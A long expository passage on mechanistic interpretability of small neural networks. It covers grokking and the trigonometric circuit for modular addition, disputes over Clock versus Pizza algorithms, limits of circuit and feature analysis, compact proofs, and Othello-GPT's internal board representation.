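Power and colleagues named this sudden late generalization *grokking*, but none of their networks generalized on x³ + xy² + y (mod 97) in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. The researchers concluded that those networks had just memorized their training data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and also found ways to train networks on arithmetic without the delay.

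Grokking allows an unusually clean comparison between two points in the training of a single network. The network answers the training questions correctly at both points, but it can answer new ones only at the later point, so something inside it must have changed. Power and colleagues found a clue to that change when they plotted the final layer's weights for modular addition and saw that the numbers formed a ring.

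In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the ring was for. They used the modulus 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and trained on a random 30% of them, about 3,830. Their network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, but with only one layer. It received a, b and an equals sign, and gave each of the 113 possible answers a score. They trained it with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that a weight stays large only if it helps reduce errors. The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training sums) and then rose to nearly 100%.

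### Adding by turning

Adding five hours on a clock moves the hour hand five twelfths of the way around. Nanda and colleagues report that their network adds in much the same way, on a circle with 113 places.

The simplest arrangement would put the numbers around the circle in order. The network instead uses arrangements in which each number is k places further around than the one before, where k is called the *frequency*. The number n then has the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. For each frequency, the network goes through three steps:

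1. It converts a and b into the angles wa and wb. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.
2. It adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which it gets from a similar identity:
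   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

Finally, it adds up each candidate's scores from all the frequencies and favors the candidate with the highest total. A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Only the right answer therefore scores 1 at every frequency.

For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, the number 55 is 55 × 14 = 770 places around the circle, which is six full turns and 92 places, or 293.1°. The number 71 ends up at place 90, or 286.7°. The two angles add up to 579.8°, which is one full turn and 219.8°. The number 13 is at the same angle, because 13 × 14 = 182 places is one full turn and 69 places, or 219.8°. The network uses coordinates rather than degrees. The first identity gives 0.39 × 0.29 − (−0.92) × (−0.96) = −0.77, which is the cosine of 219.8°.

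One frequency isn't enough in practice. The number 21 is 8 more than 13, and at frequency 14 a difference of 8 amounts to 112 places, one short of a full turn. So 21 scores 0.998 where the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35 a difference of 8 amounts to almost half a turn, and 21 scores −0.99. The network uses five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which rarely agree on a wrong answer. This is how they score four candidates if they all count equally (the real network weights them somewhat differently):

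| Frequency | 13 (right) | 14 | 21 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total (before rounding) | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The right answer is 13, but its neighbor 14 scores poorly. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 29 and 110, which are both 16 away from 13 and tie at 2.59. A person adding 55 and 71 in their head is much more likely to be off by 1 or 10 than by 16, so the model's algorithm, though correct, is nothing like ours.

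### Four lines of evidence

An algorithm might give the right answers without being the one the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence that the network uses the algorithm they describe.

They first looked for waves in the network's weights and activations. A Fourier transform breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, and with a modulus of 113 there are 56 possible frequencies. The weights that turn each input symbol into activations contained only six of these in substantial amounts, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those six. The activations of individual neurons also rose and fell regularly as a and b increased. Such regularity is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a network can contain a pattern that has no effect on its answers.

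The weights that turn neuron activity into scores give stronger evidence. If the account is right, they should depend on ten directions in activation space, one each for the cosine and sine of w(a+b) at each of the five frequencies. Ten directions did capture these weights, with a remainder of under 0.55%. Along each direction, the predicted wave explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of five cosines of w(a+b−c) explained 95% of the variation in the network's final scores across all 12,769 inputs and all 113 candidates.

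They also examined individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a short formula made from the sines and cosines of a single frequency, including products like those in step 2, explained over 85% of the neuron's variation. The neurons tuned to a given frequency also affected the scores almost entirely at that frequency. In effect, the network's neurons formed five groups, each doing the sum on a different circle.

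The last kind of evidence comes from ablation. The team measured the damage by the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers has a loss of about 4.73. The intact network's loss on test sums was 0.00000024.

- When they removed the neurons' activity along the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.
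- When they kept only those ten directions and removed all other neuron activity, the loss fell by half.

They ran a similar test on the final scores, where keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by just 3% and had no effect on accuracy.

The first ablation shows that the network needs the circles, and the second that they are enough. The account is still an approximation. It describes the other 79 neurons poorly and leaves 5% of the variation in scores unexplained, and researchers have since found networks that combine the angles differently. But this network does better without the unexplained part, so that part can hardly be a hidden table of answers.

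### What happened before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues checked how much of the algorithm was already present in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They measured *restricted loss*, which is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, and *excluded loss*, which is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. There is no reason for stored answers to depend on five particular frequencies, so removing them should barely affect a network that memorizes but should ruin the predictions of one that adds on circles.

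The two measures divide the training into three phases.

**Memorization** lasted until about epoch 1,400. The loss on the training sums and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting those sums without using the key frequencies.

**Circuit formation** lasted until about epoch 9,400. The network's answers showed almost no change, and the losses on training and test sums both stayed flat. But the excluded loss rose steadily, because the network was coming to depend on the circles for the training sums it still got right. The restricted loss also began to fall.

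**Cleanup** lasted until about epoch 14,000. The weights shrank sharply as the network shed its stored answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

So the jump in test accuracy came after the network had built the circuit. Until then, the remnants of memorization interfered with the circuit's answers to new sums. When the researchers deleted everything except the key frequencies before training had done so, the network did better on new sums.

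Weight decay seems to drive the change. Each additional sum that a network memorizes requires more weight, whereas the circuit costs the same however many sums it has to answer. With enough training sums, the circuit becomes the cheaper way to get them all right. Several of the team's experiments fit this explanation:

- Without weight decay, the network never generalized, and its excluded loss never rose.
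- With 60% or more of the table to train on, networks generalized immediately. With 10% or 20%, they hadn't done so after 40,000 epochs.
- With a modulus of 53 there are only 2,809 possible sums, so memorizing costs less. Networks trained on these sums with the usual weight decay never generalized, but they did when the team made it five times stronger.

Barez and colleagues report that this explanation also correctly predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing when its training continues on too few examples.

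Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they could be computed only after training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### The same circles in other networks

A single network could have found this solution by luck. Nanda and colleagues trained four more with different random starting weights, and all of them added on circles. These networks used different frequencies, and only three or four of them instead of five. The team then varied the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of training data. Every network that was trained with weight decay and learned to generalize used some version of the algorithm.

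More recent work has looked for it in systems that differ much more. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. Whenever a + b was kept out of the training data, b + a was too, so the model could not get the answer by swapping the numbers. The model memorized first and generalized much later, and its activations contained the products that the trigonometric identities require, at just four frequencies.

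Even a neural network may be unnecessary. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used a method with no neurons or gradient descent. In each round, it fits the training sums exactly, calculates which aspects of the input affected its answers most, and gives those aspects more influence in the next round. Its accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for the first several rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. The training error was zero in every round, so it could not be used to predict the jump. Mallinar and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method ends up carrying out the same algorithm.

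The memorization phase, by contrast, is avoidable. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, forced a transformer's activations to keep a fixed length, so that the network could store information only in their direction. Its accuracy on training and test sums then rose together from the start, and it still used waves to do the addition. The same restriction didn't help on another task, combining two rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the rearrangements matters. Those networks fitted their training data perfectly but never generalized. The restriction suits a task whose answers go around in a circle, but apparently not tasks in general.

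Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, try to explain why a network would arrange its answers in a circle. A well-known theory of classification predicts that a network with 97 possible answers will spread them over 96 dimensions to keep them as far apart as possible. Tan and colleagues calculate that this arrangement can reduce the loss by only a limited amount, however many answers there are. A circle reduces the weight-decay penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers. For a large enough modulus, even slight weight decay should therefore favor the circle. Their theory covers only a single circle, so it doesn't explain why the network of Nanda and colleagues used five.

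Whether a network generalizes also depends on how it is trained. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules, which are procedures for adjusting the weights. All the rules that led to generalization produced the same algorithm. Several others led only to memorization. One of these, *sign-SGD*, adjusts each weight based on whether it should go up or down, but not by how much. Networks trained with it got every training sum right, but their accuracy on new sums was still near 0% after 15,000 epochs.

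In the networks that Sager and colleagues trained in the standard way, waves explained only 57% of the variation in the scores, compared with the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found. But when the team fitted waves to a network's scores on the training sums, those waves alone answered every held-out sum correctly. The unexplained part of the scores varied a lot from run to run, which suggests that it doesn't come from a second method that all the networks share.

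### Scoring the network on the three criteria

**Compression** is the hardest criterion to assess. Each of the 113 possible answers takes about 6.8 bits to write down, so a table of all 12,769 sums takes about 87,000 bits. The network has roughly 226,000 weights. Even at one bit per weight, it is more than twice as large as the table, so its raw size shows no compression.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how much of that size the network needs. A trained network's weights are full of random digits left over from its starting values and from training. No program can compress random digits, so zipping the file of weights mostly measures noise. DeMoss and colleagues therefore looked for the crudest version of the network that still worked. They rounded the weights and replaced each layer's grid of weights with an approximation made from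 fewer numbers. If the loss on the training data stayed within a set tolerance, they compressed the result with an ordinary zip-like program. The size of the smallest file they got this way is an upper limit on the network's complexity, and it was 30 to 40 times smaller than the file from compressing the weights directly.

They applied this to networks learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The complexity rose while a network memorized, peaked, and then fell as it began to generalize. In networks trained without weight decay or anything similar, it rose and stayed high, and those networks never generalized. Direct compression would not have shown this, because the ordinary zipped file barely changed size during training.

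This is good evidence that the networks replaced a long description of their training data with a shorter one. DeMoss and colleagues also put their figures into a formula that guarantees a minimum accuracy on new data if a network is simple enough. None of the networks was simple enough.

The algorithm is a much shorter description. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, specified by five frequencies and five weights, the loss on test sums fell. The answers in a complete table have a short description too, but in the network, waves at the same frequencies also describe the intermediate steps, from the input symbols through the neurons to the scores.

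Counting the neurons a network uses is no substitute for identifying its algorithm. With standard training, the networks of Sager and colleagues effectively used 154 of the 256 neurons in their first hidden layer. When the team made the learning signal equally strong for every neuron, the number rose to 254, but the algorithm stayed the same. Networks that started from the smaller circuit then learned subtraction in 640 epochs on average, compared with 1,540 for those that started from the larger one, mostly because they had spare neurons to recruit. Kumar and colleagues argued that a network with well-organized internals should learn related tasks more easily. But here networks that followed the same rule learned at very different speeds, so slow learning isn't reliable evidence that a network lacks the rule.

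**Counterfactual robustness** is easier to judge. Only the two numbers in a question can vary, and the network gives the right answer for practically every pair. The range is narrow, though. We could ask EQUATION about the Moon by changing g, but we can't ask this network for a sum modulo 112, because the modulus is built into the spacing of all the angles and isn't stored as a value we could change.

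A stricter test than removing waves would be to rotate the angle for a, at each key frequency, by the amount it would change if a were one larger. If the account is right, every answer should then go up by one.

The network does very well on **systematic rule use**. It uses the same circles for every pair of numbers, and removing them ruins performance on all pairs. Deleting part of a table of sums would affect only the sums stored there. The network does use lookup tables, but they hold memorized information about individual numbers, from which it computes the sums. Its inputs are arbitrary symbols, so it can't work out where 55 belongs on a circle and has to store the position. Nanda and colleagues describe one early step, which sets how much attention each number gets, as "just a lookup table". These tables have 113 entries, one for each number, whereas a table of sums would have 12,769.

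### What the mechanism added

The network succeeded on the other 70% of the sums, though only about 30% of those held-out sums have their mirror image in the training data. It therefore could not have been using only a table of its training answers, even one combined with the swapping rule. This was clear without looking inside the network, so one might ask why anybody needed to.

Part of the answer is that other procedures would also have scored 100%. Suppose a network stored just one sum for each of the 113 possible answers. Asked for 55 + 71, it could raise one number and lower the other, trying 56 + 70, then 57 + 69, until it reached a sum it had stored. It would never make a mistake, so testing its answers could not distinguish it from a network that adds angles, but examining its weights and running ablations could.

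The mechanism also shows how the network answers the sums it trained on. Accuracy on held-out sums can't show this, because a network could apply a general rule to new sums and still look up the familiar ones. The excluded loss rules out that possibility here. The finished network gets its training sums wrong when the key frequencies are removed, so by the end of training it was calculating answers it had earlier memorized.

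During circuit formation, behavioral and mechanistic evidence disagree. At epoch 9,000 the network was failing nearly all the new sums, so it would have looked like it was memorizing on any behavioral test. But it already had a nearly complete circuit for addition, whose output was outweighed by the stored answers. Dr Benchmark could reasonably say that the network didn't yet understand addition, because it couldn't do it. Dr Decode couldn't simply say that it did, because a structure has to explain a system's success. The circuit already explained much of the network's success on the training sums, but it hadn't produced any on new ones. The network is probably best described as having learned the rule before it could use it reliably.

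By the end of training, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode no longer disagree. Dr Benchmark is satisfied because the network can answer practically every question in its field, and Dr Decode is satisfied because it does so by a general procedure that researchers have traced from input to output.

The network also illustrates Searle's point about symbols well. Power and colleagues point out that when the inputs are arbitrary symbols, some tasks with different names are the same task. For instance, multiplying the numbers 1 to 4 modulo 5 is the same as adding the numbers 0 to 3 modulo 4, if we let 1, 2, 4 and 3 stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The product 2 × 4 leaves a remainder of 3, which becomes 1 + 2 = 3 in the other notation. Addition modulo 112 and multiplication modulo 113 (leaving out zero) match in the same way. A network trained on one of them has therefore been trained on the other, and no one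 could tell from its weights which of the two its symbols are about.

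## How far a mechanistic explanation can be trusted

Other researchers have revised Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition several times. They agree that the networks place numbers around circles, but disagree about how the networks compute a sum from two positions on a circle.

### Clocks and pizzas

In the original account, the network adds two angles, as the hour hand of a clock does. To do this with coordinates, it has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). A transformer can multiply using *attention*, the step that sets how much each input symbol contributes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that every symbol contributed equally. Those networks still learned to add, but apparently by another method. The paper calls the original method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

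The Pizza method uses the point midway between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5, 8 + 6 and 11 + 3 all make 2. The midpoint of 9 and 5 and the midpoint of 8 and 6 both lie toward 7, while the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies toward 1. All three are on the line across the clock face from 1 to 7, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that makes 2. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from whichever line is nearest the midpoint. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

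The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the center of the clock, where all the lines cross. This weakness appears in the score that each method gives a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is 1 when a and b are equal and close to 0 when they are almost opposite. A Pizza network's score for the right answer should therefore depend on the gap between a and b, unlike a Clock network's. Zhong and colleagues measured this with *distance irrelevance*, which is near 0 if the gap explains almost all the variation in that score and near 1 if it explains almost none. It was 0.17 for a network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

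They also limited the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network got 33% of all sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one algorithm, the "approximate Chinese remainder theorem". The ordinary theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. This can't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime and has no factors like 7 and 13 to divide by. But each frequency can narrow the answer down to a group of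 candidates that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. In the earlier sum of 55 and 71, for example, frequency 35 eliminated the wrong answer 21, and frequency 52 eliminated 29.

The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in networks of both types, with prime and non-prime moduli. They compared the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

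Later that year, an overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), challenged the Clock in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They examined the input that each neuron receives just after the attention step, which is roughly the sum of two waves, one that depends on a and one that depends on b. They proved that if the two waves are aligned in every neuron, the inputs at each frequency form a filled disc, as in the Pizza method. If the alignments are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. Under the paper's assumptions, the inputs can't form the Clock's circle.

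The team then trained hundreds of networks, some with fixed attention and some with ordinary attention. The two types were almost indistinguishable, and in both, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together. The team also found a disc in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Zhong and colleagues' networks do differ in their final scores, but this is weaker evidence of two algorithms than it first seemed.

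Measurements from November 2026 rule out the Pizza in the networks tested, but they don't show that any transformer uses the Clock. Sager and colleagues found a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, even higher than in the original Clock network. However, their networks aren't transformers. They receive a and b side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with this design form a torus, whose scores, like the Clock's, don't depend on the gap between the numbers.

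Sager and colleagues also showed that a good fit can be misleading. They made up a set of scores that followed the Pizza formula exactly, and the Clock's waves still explained 81% of the variation. They therefore tested adding the Pizza formula to the Clock fit, which explained another 19 percentage points of the variation for the made-up scores but at most 0.12 points for their real networks.

Researchers have a similar dispute about networks that combine rearrangements of a few objects. As McCracken and colleagues recount it, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks treat each rearrangement as a mathematical operator, such as a matrix, and combine the operators, just as the Clock combines rotations. Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained in the same way and found that they sort rearrangements into groups called *cosets*. One coset might contain every rearrangement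 that moves the first object to third place. If a network can identify several cosets that contain the answer, it can find the one rearrangement they share. McCracken and colleagues see this as support for their own account, in which networks also find answers by combining groups.

None of these revisions suggests that the networks use a table of sums. In every version of the explanation, a network gives each number a position on a few circles and combines the positions to get an answer. The evidence against a table comes from testing the networks on new sums and from removing the key frequencies, and it doesn't depend on how the networks combine the positions. Similarly, we can know that a student worked out a multiplication on paper without knowing the order in which they added the columns.

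The exact method still matters for other predictions. For example, a Pizza network limited to one circle should fail when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on that circle, but a Clock network shouldn't.

### Many explanations of one network

In these disputes, researchers mostly compare different networks, each of which might have one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network can have several. They trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had only two layers of three neurons, so they could search it exhaustively.

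They first looked for circuits by testing every possible subset of the network's parts with everything else deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different ways to build XOR from simpler gates and searching for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of each. They tested each match by copying the neurons' activations from one input to another. This should change the network's answer in the same way that copying the matching gate's value changes the algorithm's answer. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they had 159 different placements in the network.

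As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

One reply is that a network can have more than one correct explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists explain organisms in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and that none of these levels is the only real one. This is a good reply when two explanations describe different levels, as the approximate remainder theorem and the Pizza do. It is less convincing here, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations that describe the same level and conflict over which gates the network uses or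 where they are.

To settle a dispute about memorization, the explanations only have to agree on whether the network computes its answers or looks them up. XOR is a poor test of this because it has only four possible inputs, and a table of four answers is about as short as any rule. An explanation of modular addition has to account for thousands of answers, so fewer explanations may fit. But Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why. They found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

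### When the analysis does the computing

A step in an algorithm rarely corresponds to a single neuron. Researchers therefore often train a map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. To test the map, they replace that variable's coordinates with the ones from another input, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. The score is how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. In most studies the map is linear, here a rotation of the activation space.

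*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without that restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, some map will perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and has, for each possible answer, some set of activations that would produce it. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself. It can recover the original inputs from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply activations that make the network give that answer.

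They found that this can happen in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched 100% of the time in models whose weights were still random. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

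The complicated maps had partly memorized their training data, and the match no longer held when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't in it. Researchers can test a map on new inputs, and on a network with random weights, before relying on it. They can also allow only linear maps, but a network may store some information that a linear map can't recover. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

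Even a simple formula can already contain the answer that researchers are looking for. Sager and colleagues fitted waves to their networks' training scores, and those waves also answered every new sum correctly. This does not show that the networks learned a general rule, because the waves depend only on a + b − c, which builds addition into them. The same waves, fitted to a table of correct training answers, would also peak at the right answer for new sums.

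Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They filtered the weights that read a and b, treating the two numbers separately, and left the network to do the addition. When they kept only the six strongest of the 15 possible frequencies, the network answered 86% of new sums correctly, compared with 40% when they kept six at random. Removing the six strongest reduced its accuracy to 19%, whereas removing six at random left it at 62%. Friedman and Duede's complaint that mechanistic methods are fragile applies much less to an intervention like this, which trains no map and includes a comparison with randomly chosen frequencies.

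### Interpretable features in random networks

Features are also open to doubt. Researchers often find them in language models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few directions from a long list. The list can contain tens of thousands of directions, too many for people to examine, so researchers have a language model describe the text that activates each one. They then score how well the description predicts where else that direction will be active.

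A high score does not by itself show that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies often scored about as well as those from the trained models. As a further control, they gave a model new random numbers for a word every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

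The control suggests an explanation. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still receives the same numbers each time "Tuesday" appears in its input. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict the feature's activity very well.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they mostly remained tied to one word or a few. So a trained model's features can reflect what it has learned, but a good description score doesn't show that they do. The evidence for Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature is better because researchers also tested it by intervening on it.

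### Explanations that come with a guarantee

A good explanation of a network should let us predict how well the network performs without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this by converting an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. The explanation is better if the proof takes less computation or guarantees higher accuracy.

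"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible questions. The transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference. A proof of the transformers' accuracy can use these facts to cover many questions at once, but it has to assume worst-case values for any part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

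| Proof | Computing steps | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every question | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network into three paths and check each one exhaustively | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the paths work | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses much more, because the explanation is only approximate. The network contains many small irregularities that Gross and colleagues couldn't explain. These do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that their harmful effects all add up. This allowance can grow quickly with the number of parts in a network, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

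Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because these proofs test an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. If a network had memorized a table of unrelated answers, a proof would have to check the entries one by one, so a proof that takes much less computation to check is good evidence that the network does something else. Failing to find such a proof is not evidence of a table, since the researchers may not have understood the network well enough.

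The method has also helped to fill a gap in the account of the Pizza, in which the network has to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues knew that it did, but only from trying every input. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 plus 5 is 2, but the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling that angle gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. Doubling also gives the right answer when the midpoint lies in the direction of 1.

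Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how. Each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. The neurons are tuned to different angles, spread fairly evenly around the circle. If φ is the angle for one neuron, its contribution to the score for c is like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and all the rectangles together approximate the total area:

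∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct sum. Using the weights alone, Yip and colleagues proved a limit on the error of this approximation. The calculation goes through the neurons and the 59 numbers without testing all 3,481 pairs. They found the same structure in another 150 networks.

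Their work also helps explain why the Clock and the Pizza were so hard to tell apart. The networks make some use of circles with twice the main frequencies. Two numbers half a turn apart on a main circle are at the same point on the doubled one, because they are a full turn apart there. The doubled circle therefore works best where the main one fails, so the combined scores look more like the Clock's than the Pizza formula would suggest.

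### The tools in late 2026

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the standards of mechanistic interpretability as still evolving and propose a common framework for evaluating the field's claims. They also list problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat training from a different random start.

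The survey also covers newer tools called *transcoders*, which learn to imitate how part of a network transforms its input. An autoencoder only describes the activations at one point, so transcoders are more useful for tracing a circuit from one layer to the next. But a circuit traced this way runs through the transcoders that replace parts of the network, so researchers still have to intervene on the original network to find out whether it works the same way.

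## Board games and maps: do sequence models track the world?

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is always 2, but the legal moves in a board game depend on where the pieces are, which depends on every earlier move. Researchers have used games, city streets and planetary orbits to test whether *sequence models* (networks trained to predict the next item in a list) track a changing situation or rely only on patterns in the list.

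People usually ask whether such a network has a "world model", but they mean different things by it. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses a modest definition, on which a world model is an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state behind the data, such as the position of the pieces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) asks for more, namely that the model capture the simple mechanisms that determine why things happen. It helps to separate three claims:

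- **The network represents the state.** Its activations carry the position of the pieces.
- **The network uses the representation.** Its answers depend on it.
- **The network computes the state by a general rule.** It applies one procedure everywhere, instead of a collection of shortcuts for particular cases.

A network could do the first without the second, or the first two without the third.

### A network that has never seen the board

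In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then flip to that color. A player who has no legal move passes. A disc can change color many times, so a list of the moves shows which squares are full but not who currently holds them.

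In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on these lists. It received each game as a series of up to 60 symbols, one for each square outside the middle four, with no rules, picture of the board, or information about which squares were neighbors. Its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal but not which are good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

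To test for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's top prediction was still an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

The network must be doing something other than looking up games in a table, though this test can't show what. Othello has so many possible games that 20 million cover almost none of them. Because the four first moves are equivalent under rotation or reflection, a skeptic might suggest adding a rule for turning the board, like the rule for swapping numbers in addition, but the table would still rarely contain the game in question.

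### Finding the board in the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer, which can detect more complicated patterns, got only 1.7% wrong.

The trained network must have computed most of the board state itself, rather than leaving that to these more powerful probes. The same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network, even though that network's activations also carry information about the moves. This comparison addresses Goldstein and Levinstein's warning that a probe might work out the board itself.

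*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) offered a simpler explanation for the failure of the linear probes. The researchers used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The probes' accuracy in reading the board rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

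Labeling discs as black or white gives the same information as labeling them as mine or yours, if we know whose turn it is. But a disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. Converting between the two labelings therefore takes an operation like XOR, which a linear probe can't perform. The network's labeling, mine or yours, also suits its task better, since the rules are the same for both players. Some of the network's attention components attend only to every second move, as we would expect if it sorts moves into mine and yours.

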